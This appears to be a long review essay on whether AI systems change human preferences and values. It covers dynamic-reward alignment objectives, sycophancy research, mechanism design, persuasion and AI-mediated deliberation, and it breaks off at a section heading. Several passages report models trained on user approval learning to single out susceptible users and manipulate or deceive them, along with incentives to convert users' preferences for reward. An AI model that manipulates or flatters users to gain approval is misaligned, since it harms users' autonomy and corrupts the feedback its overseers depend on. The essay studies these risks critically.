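Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward, though only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. It has a reason to ask questions and accept correction because the person's behaviour is evidence about what it should do.

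In the formal game, the reward function is chosen at random before the first move and never changes. The robot may be very uncertain about what the person wants, and its actions can change what the person does, but they cannot change what the person wants. If a real robot did change someone's wants, a program built on this model would treat the new behaviour as better evidence about the old wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes part of this model by letting the person discover their own reward through experience, but that reward is still fixed from the start.

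### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build the change into the mathematics. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and one reward function R. They replace it with a dynamic-reward version:

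M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

Θ is the set of cognitive states a person could be in. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the AI system's action a leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′, so the system can affect both. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone in cognitive state θ would give to what happened.

A person in one cognitive state, θ, can also score events that happen while they are in another. For example, someone sober can say how friends should treat them when drunk. A simpler model might add θ to the state and keep a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues object that such a model is naturally read as using only the person's judgement at the moment of the event, which settles by default the question they want to ask.

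In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives −100 to each step on which the system shows him conspiracy theories and +10 to each step on which it doesn't. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives +100 when it shows them and −100 when it doesn't.

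Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, and he scores each step from the state he is in when it begins. He gives the first dose of conspiracies −100, because he is still natural Bob, and every later dose +100. Over H steps, constant influence therefore totals 100H − 200 and inaction totals 10H. Inaction scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but influence scores higher over three (100 against 30) and ten (800 against 100). For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

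Whether this result is bad depends on which Bob judges it. Over ten steps, natural Bob would score constant influence at −1,000 and inaction at +100, while converted Bob would score constant influence at +1,000 and inaction at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

Most readers will side with natural Bob, but they can't justify this from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is lying tired on her sofa. Tired Diana dislikes being nudged, but energetic Diana is glad of it and would want the nudge even on days when she felt tired. Many people who would protect Bob from influence would let the trainer nudge Diana. If they are right about both, no rule based only on the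 mathematical structure can get both cases right.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy π with an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. It plays the part of the no-AI baseline. A policy influences the person if

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop),

in other words if it changes the probabilities of the paths their cognitive state might take. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. Nobody has to intend the influence, and it can even be a side effect. If an objective rewarded a system for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people's views, this would count as an influence incentive too.

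It is often unclear what doing nothing would be, since a news feed, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues, in one example, take the default to be the news that other users have voted up, and acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Eight objectives

Since the different Bobs disagree, whoever trains the system has to decide whose scores to add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so.

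| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | Best policy for Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Influence him | Rewards moving people into states that are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Influence him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Whatever he wanted at the start | Can lock in the starting view, or satisfy it at the later person's expense |
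| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but only policies that leave their natural course unchanged are allowed | Leave him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no regard to later steps | Whatever he wants at that moment | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
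| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the version chosen | Somebody must choose the version, and the policy can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Leave him alone | May allow only inaction |

Several of these resemble existing methods, though Carroll and colleagues stress that the match depends on simplifying assumptions. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning on clicks is close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF is close to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. It is also close to myopic reward when each answer counts as a separate step. Privileged reward includes proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they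 knew more and thought faster.

A system that optimises a person's initial reward can still have an incentive to change that person's preferences, even though later preferences don't count towards its objective. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a company learns his preferences. The best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracy content and, if he drifts back to his natural state, to convert him again over his objections. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, because if he is still converted, he will ask for more of the same.

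Lock-in can happen even if the person's initial view isn't bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking video game in which a player at first cares only about delivering plates, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot teammate trained on the player's initial preferences has an incentive to block the way to the onions, because a player who became interested in them would deliver fewer plates.

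The same objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, even after he became unhappy and lost the ambition.

Shortening the horizon is more practical, and it would protect natural Bob, who isn't worth converting when the horizon is shorter than three steps. It also prevents a system from learning any influence that takes more steps than the horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for cases where a person can move between two cognitive states in one direction only. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, real-time reward favours making the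 change once the horizon is long enough.

But some influence brings an immediate reward. A clickbait headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, and optimising over a one-step horizon leaves out that later loss. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason. With a longer horizon, though, a system might learn that it can make people addicted.

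One of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases shows how irregularly the incentive to influence a person can vary with the planning horizon. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence gives more total reward only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. So a designer choosing a safe horizon first needs to know what kinds of influence are possible and at which horizons each would give more reward than leaving the person alone.

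Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, instead allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. ("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", and "Pareto" means that, among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another.) For Bob, however, every step of influence replaces natural Bob's +10 with −100. A single dose of conspiracies therefore makes the policy worse than inaction by natural Bob's standards, which rules it out however much converted Bob likes it. The trainer must leave Diana on her sofa for the same reason.

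The rule is sometimes less strict. In another example, an assistant can raise a man's anxiety about dehydration to make him drink more water, and ParetoUD allows moderate pressure. But the more a person's possible selves disagree, the closer the rule comes to forbidding everything, and such disagreement is why a new objective was needed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single right objective. They are still fairly hopeful about building acceptable assistants, because people help one another without having solved the problem.

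### What training on feedback has produced

These examples show what an objective rewards, but whether language models learn to get that reward has to be tested. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users and found that they learned manipulative and deceptive ways to get it. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and manipulate them while treating the rest normally, so the manipulation might not have shown up in an average over all users. Because other language models played the users, the experiment can't show how often real people would reward the same behaviour.

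Most of the later evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Sycophancy differs from manipulation in that the model changes its answer to suit the user's view instead of changing the user. Carroll and colleagues can still treat flattery as influence, because θ includes emotions. An annotator reads an answer before judging it, and one who feels flattered may give it a better mark, so a horizon of one step doesn't prevent this kind of influence.

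The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them and RLHF teaches models to give such answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured whether the models agreed with users' opinions, gave overly comforting personal advice, and gave up correct answers when users objected.

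Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers.

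The study does not rule out the usual explanation. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on Yang and colleagues' internal measure of sycophancy, so the comparisons did favour it somewhat. More capable models, which had themselves been through preference training, also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and some of the annotators' taste for agreement may have reached the small models through that data.

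Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. If a model gives the right answer 18 times the probability of a wrong one, a user's claim has to multiply the odds of the wrong answer by at least 18 to change the model's choice. Training after the base stage usually makes models more confident in their answers, so a finished model may change its answer less often than its base model even when the user's claim shifts the odds just as much.

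In 13 versions of open models, Yao and colleagues separated deference to a claim in the prompt from giving way when a user objects. They found that the deference comes from pre-training and the giving way from later training. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. When a user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answers, and every version with further training dropped its answers more often than its base model did.

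This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' results, in which base models gave up between 59% and 78% of their correct answers. The results may differ because Yao and colleagues' user said only that the answer seemed wrong, whereas Yang and colleagues' user went on to claim authority, offer arguments and cite sources. Further training in Yao and colleagues' study also includes supervised fine-tuning, so the result can't be attributed to preference training in particular.

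In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the human comparisons directly, using an AI grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries to study differences in values. The largest gaps often came from cases where the user was right and a model should learn to agree.

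When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3. So the "human preferences" used in RLHF depend a good deal on who the judges are and what they think their job is. A developer can choose judges who favour agreement less, but someone then has to decide that those judges' preferences are better to train on.

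Training can also produce sycophancy when no person supplies the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge told to stress values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judge was told to play those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Similarly, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that fine-tuning for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on plain questions and by about 11 when the user had stated a belief.

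Removing human feedback would therefore not remove sycophancy, and RLHF as a whole is less responsible for it than people usually claim. There is stronger evidence against rewarding a model when the user it is talking to approves of its response, but the clearest experiment used simulated users.

### Moral answers that change from day to day

Human feedback would be a difficult target even if models had no effect on it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years of life to be gained, drinking and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

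On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were less consistent when the choice was difficult, when they took more of the patients' features into account, and, to a modest degree, when they took longer to decide. Statistical models fitted to one person's answers in different sessions also agreed less as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

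Keswani and colleagues found that participants were harder to predict when both their answers and the models fitted to them were unstable than when both were stable. A neural network trained on each person's own choices with a Bradley–Terry objective had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points, but this model made more errors for every group. Errors for the unstable participants also tended to increase with time since training.

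No AI system advised the participants, so the study concerns stability and provides no evidence about causal independence. But it gives researchers who study AI influence another reason to use a no-AI baseline.

It also shows that the Bradley–Terry formula can represent wavering but not a change of mind. If a person picks patient A eight times out of ten, the formula gives A a lead of about 1.4, whether the person wavered throughout or chose A in the first eight presentations, thought again, and chose B in the last two. This is because the formula ignores the order of the answers.

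Even the order might not be enough. Many of the more stable participants relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they thought, or just tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons. The participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions over a matter of days, so results might differ for doctors or over longer periods.

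### How far the defence of a fixed reward goes

Alignment researchers have raised the problem of influence themselves. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell warned that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can do better by making its users more predictable than by learning what they like. Russell and Anca Dragan both worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and on the dynamic-reward model. In 2016 they used a fixed reward because it let them study another problem, a robot's uncertainty about its goal, and evidently not because they thought human preferences never change.

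There is also a mathematical argument for using a fixed reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once someone has chosen an objective, any dynamic-reward problem can be rewritten as an ordinary one with a fixed reward. The rewritten problem includes the whole history in the state, with every cognitive state the person has passed through, and gives the reward at the end. A fixed reward can therefore penalise influence, and could even score an assistant by the norms of its role, whatever the user prefers. But the proof doesn't help anyone choose the objective, and calculating the reward requires information about how the person changed.

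A typical RLHF reward model has no such information. Its input is a prompt and an answer, sometimes with the earlier conversation, but not what the user believed beforehand or would have believed without the language model. Although both are fixed, it can therefore take much less into account than the reward in the proof.

Treating human preferences as fixed hardly matters for some training. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors judged answers to separate prompts, so the model could not influence any one contractor over weeks, and it received no reward for changing the views of its eventual users. A fixed reward is a reasonable simplification in that case, except that a single answer can still influence its reader.

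The defence is much weaker when a company trains on reactions from the people it serves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The case shows that a leading company trained a widely used model on users' own reactions, though not that the model changed anyone's values. Carroll and colleagues' model implies that such training creates an incentive to influence users if they can be influenced and the horizon is long enough for influence to increase the reward.

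A user who has always held an opinion and a user who got it from the model last month may both give a thumbs-up when the model repeats it. To tell them apart, a company would need a no-AI baseline, such as similar users who never discuss the subject with the model. Outsiders can't easily check whether such a baseline is needed because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the detailed training recipes of the most advanced models are not public. A company that found its model had changed users' opinions would still have to decide, as with Bob and Diana, which changes to stop rewarding.

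## Mechanism design: collective choice from preferences taken as given

RLHF depends on annotators choosing the answer they prefer, and annotators usually have little to gain from lying. Mechanism designers work on cases where people do have something to gain. If farmers split the cost of a drainage system according to how much each wants it, every farmer has a reason to claim he hardly wants it. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that, for this reason, no mechanism could provide public goods efficiently. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) reports that economists generally believed something similar until about 1970.

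The solutions that followed make honest reporting the best strategy for people with almost any preferences. People therefore still report honestly after an AI system has changed their preferences, but the changed preferences can lead to a different decision.

### Types and truthfulness

In the standard model, each person i has a type tᵢ, which is whatever she knows and the designer doesn't, such as how much a project is worth to her. She sends in a report, which may be false. An outcome rule f turns everyone's reports into a decision, and a payment rule pᵢ sets what each person pays. Write vᵢ(x, tᵢ) for the value of decision x to someone of type tᵢ. A mechanism is truthful if nobody can gain by lying, whatever other people report:

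vᵢ(f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ), tᵢ) − pᵢ(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(r, r₋ᵢ), tᵢ) − pᵢ(r, r₋ᵢ),

for every type tᵢ, every false report r and every combination r₋ᵢ of reports from the others. The left side is what she gets by telling the truth and the right side is what she gets by lying. Her true type is the same on both sides, so the condition compares two reports by one person with one set of preferences.

Designers can concentrate on mechanisms of this kind because a truthful mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium of any other mechanism, a result called the revelation principle. Suppose a bidder who values a painting at 100 does best to bid 80 in some complicated auction. The designer can replace that auction with one that asks for her valuation and, if she answers 100, bids 80 for her. If she could gain by answering 90 instead, she could also have gained in the original auction by bidding as someone with a valuation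 of 90 would, so 80 would not have been her best bid. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses the same framework with a regulator as the designer and AI companies as the participants.

Economists also use the types to measure a mechanism's success. In the simplest case, a decision x is efficient if it maximises the total v₁(x, t₁) + … + vₙ(x, tₙ). If the types change, the efficient decision may change too. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design acknowledges this dependence, explaining that a rule leads to predicted outcomes "for given assumptions about participants' preferences and beliefs". Hwang and Bowles (2017) say more bluntly that in modern mechanism design "preferences are exogenous".

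### A Clarke tax with an AI adviser

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed in the early 1970s that Samuelson had been too pessimistic. Under a Clarke tax, people report what a project is worth to them, and the project goes ahead if the total is positive. A person pays only if her report changes the decision, and she pays what the others lose by the change.

Suppose three neighbours are considering a project and have already agreed how to share its cost. Once each has paid their share, the first would be £30 better off, the second £25 worse off and the third £10 worse off. The total is −£5, so the rule rejects the project. Then the third neighbour talks to an AI adviser and comes to see the project as a loss of only £2.

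| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbour's value | +30 | +30 |
| Second neighbour's value | −25 | −25 |
| Third neighbour's value | −10 | −2 |
| Total | −5 | +3 |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |
| Clarke tax | Second pays 20, third pays 5 | First pays 27 |

After the advice, the first neighbour pays £27 because the other two would together be £27 better off without the project. He still gains £3, so he has no reason to understate his value.

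The third neighbour has no reason to lie either, before or after. If she values the project at −10, reporting this truthfully means paying the £5 tax, while reporting −2 would let the project through and leave her £10 worse off. If she values it at −2, reporting this truthfully means a £2 loss, while reporting −10 would stop the project but make her pay the £5 tax. Every report in both columns is truthful, but the adviser still decided the outcome.

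A well-known drawback of the tax is that the £27 has to leave the group. If the neighbours shared it out among themselves, they would have a reason to lie again.

The mechanism also gives the first neighbour a reason to pay for the adviser. Without the advice, he gains nothing. With the advice, the third neighbour's value rises to −£2 and he gains £3. If it had risen to +£5, his tax would have been £20 and his gain £10. Once the project has enough support to go ahead, each further pound the adviser adds to her value takes a pound off his tax, until the other two no longer object on balance. So although the mechanism removes the reward for lying about one's own preferences, people can still gain by changing a neighbour's.

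### Resistance to lying and resistance to influence

A mechanism that resisted influence would make the same decision as it would have made without the AI system. If t⁰ is people's types without the system and t is their types after it has influenced them, the decision rule f must satisfy f(t) = f(t⁰). Truthfulness doesn't imply this, because it ensures only that f receives t, and its definition doesn't involve t⁰.

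No outcome rule can meet the requirement in general unless it ignores people's preferences. If a person's preferences ever affect the decision, then two of her possible types lead to different decisions, and an adviser who can move her from one type to the other controls the result. The designer would need information beyond the reports, such as what she thought before she met the adviser.

Rules differ in how much influence it takes to change their result. If the three neighbours had taken a majority vote, the project would have lost by two to one both times, because the third neighbour still opposed it at −2. Majority voting is less sensitive here because it ignores how strongly people feel, which is also why many economists would prefer the Clarke tax. Dictatorship, where one person decides, is more vulnerable to influence because an adviser needs to persuade only the dictator. Yet Allan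 Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, in quite general settings where the Clarke tax isn't available, dictatorship is the only rule that makes lying pointless for everyone.

The neighbours' reports, like annotators' comparisons in RLHF, don't show why anyone changed their answer. The third neighbour reports −2 whether the adviser told her truthfully that the building work would take a week rather than a month, lied to her about this, or got her to care less about noise.

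### When the incentive changes the preference

Economists knew long before modern AI that institutions can affect what people want. Bowles (1998) reviewed models and evidence in *Endogenous Preferences* and argued that the way a society organises its economy influences people's tastes, values and view of their choices. If he is right, a mechanism can change the preferences it was designed to satisfy, even when no adviser influences them.

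The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began fining parents who came more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

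| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that introduced a fine, and it stayed high after they removed it. The centres without a fine serve as a baseline, so it is hard to attribute the rise to the season or the traffic.

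The cause is less clear. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine may have turned a favour from the teacher into a service that parents could buy with a clear conscience, and that parents still saw it that way after the price fell to zero. In that case, the fine changed their values. But Gneezy and Rustichini also describe a model in which entirely selfish parents keep the same preferences throughout. At first, these parents don't know what the owner will do if they are late too often, and she might expel their child. They infer from the fine that she will do nothing worse, and they still believe this after she withdraws it. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data can't rule out either explanation.

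In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini again found that lateness rose with the fine and didn't fall afterwards. The increase was larger among families who were already often late. However, when Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation in online surveys for *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness didn't change. People may be poor at predicting their own behaviour, so the surveys don't refute the field studies, but they do make the explanation based on values less secure.

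Bowles and Hwang (2008), in *Social preferences and public economics*, worked out what a planner should do if incentives affect values. In their model, people contribute to a public good partly because they think it is right. A subsidy s adds directly to their motivation to contribute, but it also changes their moral motivation by λs, so its total effect on motivation is (1 + λ)s. Most economists implicitly set λ to zero, which Bowles and Hwang call the separability assumption. If λ is negative, the subsidy crowds out moral motivation, and if λ is below −1, it reduces contributions.

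A planner who knows about crowding out will sometimes use larger subsidies than one who does not. Suppose that getting enough people to train in first aid takes a push of 6. A naive planner offers a subsidy of 6, but if λ is −0.5, people feel a push of only 3. A planner who knows this must offer 12. In one of Bowles and Hwang's simulations, where the planner wants to maximise welfare instead of hitting a target, the best subsidy rises from 0.671 without crowding out to 0.769 when λ is −0.9, even though contributions fall by almost nine-tenths. The public good in the simulation has strongly diminishing returns, so the few remaining contributions are very valuable.

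Bowles and Hwang observe that economic theory could abandon separability, and their own model does so with a single extra parameter, λ. But using the model also requires deciding what counts as welfare. In the main version, the planner adds up citizens' satisfaction, including the moral satisfaction that the subsidy itself has altered. Bowles and Hwang also consider a planner who counts only material costs and benefits. Either planner may respond to crowding out with a larger subsidy, but they are maximising different things, and knowing λ would not settle which of these a planner should maximise.

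### Persuasion with fixed values

Economists also have a theory of influence through information. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to carry out and must report the result honestly. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge knows this and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone.

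The prosecutor does best with a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants then has a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts them all, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty and knows how the prosecutor designed the test. She is right about 70 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

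In this model, the judge's beliefs must average 30% across all 100 defendants, so they can go up for some only if they go down for others. Real users who don't know how an AI adviser selects its information don't have this protection, and the adviser could make most of them more confident of the same falsehood.

In the theory, the prosecutor can change the judge's beliefs but not her values. Her threshold of 50% reflects how bad she thinks it is to convict an innocent person compared with acquitting a guilty one. If he could also make wrongful convictions trouble her less, so that she convicted at 40%, he could design a test that convicted 75 defendants out of 100. When her values are fixed, an economist can tell whether information helped her by counting how often she was right. If her threshold changes, the economist could weigh her mistakes by either her old values or her new ones.

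### Voting on what a model should do

Because annotators disagree, alignment researchers have turned to social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use the theory to decide which people provide input, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it.

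RLHF already combines people's preferences, though its developers seldom describe it as voting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers in the same order as the voting rule known as the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

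Adding an alternative can reverse which of two answers gets the higher reward. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. With only these two, A gets the higher reward. Now add C, a slightly clumsier rewording of B. The 55 rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. If every pair is compared equally often, A wins 55% of its comparisons. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 72.5%, so B now gets the higher reward.

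Nobody changed her mind between the two votes. In RLHF, a language model usually writes the candidate answers, and Halpern and colleagues point out that such models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. An AI system can therefore affect a collective decision through the list of options, even if people's values are completely causally independent of it. Other voting rules help with this problem. If developers first record only the majority winner of each comparison, as many do, answers rank by the number of comparisons they win, and A is ahead again with two.

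Researchers can also choose more representative annotators, but if a population has used a chatbot for a year, even a perfectly representative sample of it will reflect the chatbot's influence.

Developers can also ask the public for general principles. In constitutional AI, a model learns from an AI judge that applies a written list of principles, the constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. The model didn't exist when people voted, so it could not have influenced them, although earlier systems could have. This is an advantage over ratings from a model's own users. Halpern and colleagues note that someone still has to use discretion when principles conflict. In constitutional AI, much of that discretion belongs to the AI judge.

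### The Habermas Machine

In these examples, people form their preferences before a rule combines them. An AI mediator is involved in both steps, because it collects people's opinions and then gives them something to read that may change those opinions.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes such a mediator, built at Google DeepMind and named the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in the United Kingdom discussed questions about Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage, climate change and childcare. Each participant wrote an opinion, and the system drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse. The participants criticised the draft, and the system revised it.

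The experiments involved 5,734 people, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many participants changed their views, and their positions moved closer together. Groups that only shared their opinions with one another did not become less divided, so Tessler and colleagues have good evidence that the mediation caused the change. The participants' views were therefore not causally independent of the AI, and the researchers counted this influence as a success.

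The shifts in participants' views may well have been reasonable, since people who read a fair summary of the other side's view often have good reason to reconsider their own. Tessler and colleagues concluded that the shifts did not come from bias in the AI system, and *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"* (2024) quotes Tessler as saying that the model "was not trained to be persuasive".

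However, the researchers trained it to maximise the group's approval ratings, which a statement can raise either by fitting people's existing opinions or by changing them. Suppose five people would each give a statement 4 out of 7 based on the opinions they arrived with. If reading it moves two of them towards its position and they give it 6, the average rises to 4.8. A reward model trained on such ratings would score the statement at 4.8, whether the extra 0.8 came from a good argument or a soothing phrase. A test for political bias might not detect this influence, because a mediator can gain approval by drawing people together without favouring either side.

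The design provides a partial remedy. Participants wrote down their opinions before they read anything from the system, so researchers can compare the final statement with each person's original opinion. The comparison would show how much people's opinions had changed, but not whether they had changed for good reasons.

A similar difficulty arises when AI systems design the mechanisms. The method in *HCMD-zero* (2022) learns the rules of an economic game from participants, who play under two sets of rules and vote for the one they want to play again. It needs no assumptions about what people value, which is an improvement on much of the earlier work. But people vote after playing, so rules that made players more selfish could then win their votes because of that selfishness.

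*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, which discusses the Habermas Machine, notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, on the Communications of the ACM's blog, accepts the statistics from the Habermas Machine experiment but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic debate. Higher approval ratings would not answer this concern, because it is about the purpose of deliberation.

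### How much of the theory needs independence

The proof that the Clarke tax is truthful doesn't require people's values to be independent of AI. It holds whether the third neighbour's value is −10 or −2, as long as that value doesn't depend on what she reports. Much of mechanism design doesn't require independence from AI either. For example, when a regulator wants a company to reveal how often its model fails, the private information is a fact about the model, and persuading the company's managers would not change it.

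The revelation principle needs a stronger assumption. Its proof replaces a whole process with a single question and assumes that people's types are the same in both. If an evening's discussion among the neighbours would have moved the third from −10 to −2, a questionnaire given without that discussion records −10 and leads to the opposite decision.

A theorist can repair this by giving her a more complicated type, "−10 without the discussion and −2 after it". This type is fixed, so the proof works again, but she would need to predict how an argument she hasn't heard would affect her. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* makes a comparable repair for a whole economy, modelling people's attitudes to risk as dependent on the market risks they have faced. So when economists want to predict what people will do, independence is a simplification they can remove if they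 use harder mathematics and more data.

The assumption that preferences are given is much harder to remove from the definition of efficiency. The more complicated type contains two values for the project, and the total is −5 with one and +3 with the other. If the third neighbour changed her mind only because she learned a relevant fact, most economists would use her new value, −2, because her goals were the same and she was better informed. If the adviser changed what she cares about, the theory gives no reason to prefer either number. Carroll and colleagues' rewriting of changing rewards as a single fixed reward had the same limitation, since somebody first had to choose the objective.

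Accounts of alignment that borrow from economics have the same gap. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a principal–agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another. He argues that misalignment can arise from a badly specified objective, from unequal information, or from conflict among the people the system should serve. His framework makes it natural to ask for whom a system is aligned. But a system could also reduce the mismatch between its objective and its users' objectives by changing the users, as in Kanwal and Tran's objection to tests based on expressed preferences.

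## Evidence that AI systems change human beliefs and values

Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments to test whether AI systems change the people who use them. In most of them, people rate a statement, talk to a chatbot or read something it wrote, and then rate the statement again. A comparison group does something else between the two ratings, which provides a baseline with little or no AI influence.

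Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that five-minute conversations changed people's moral values for at least two weeks. Most other researchers claim only that AI changed people's beliefs about a fact or opinions of a policy. People can change their minds about either without changing what they care about. If researchers told the system to persuade, their results may also overstate how much a chatbot influences someone who asks for help with an essay.

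### Sad faces and moving dots

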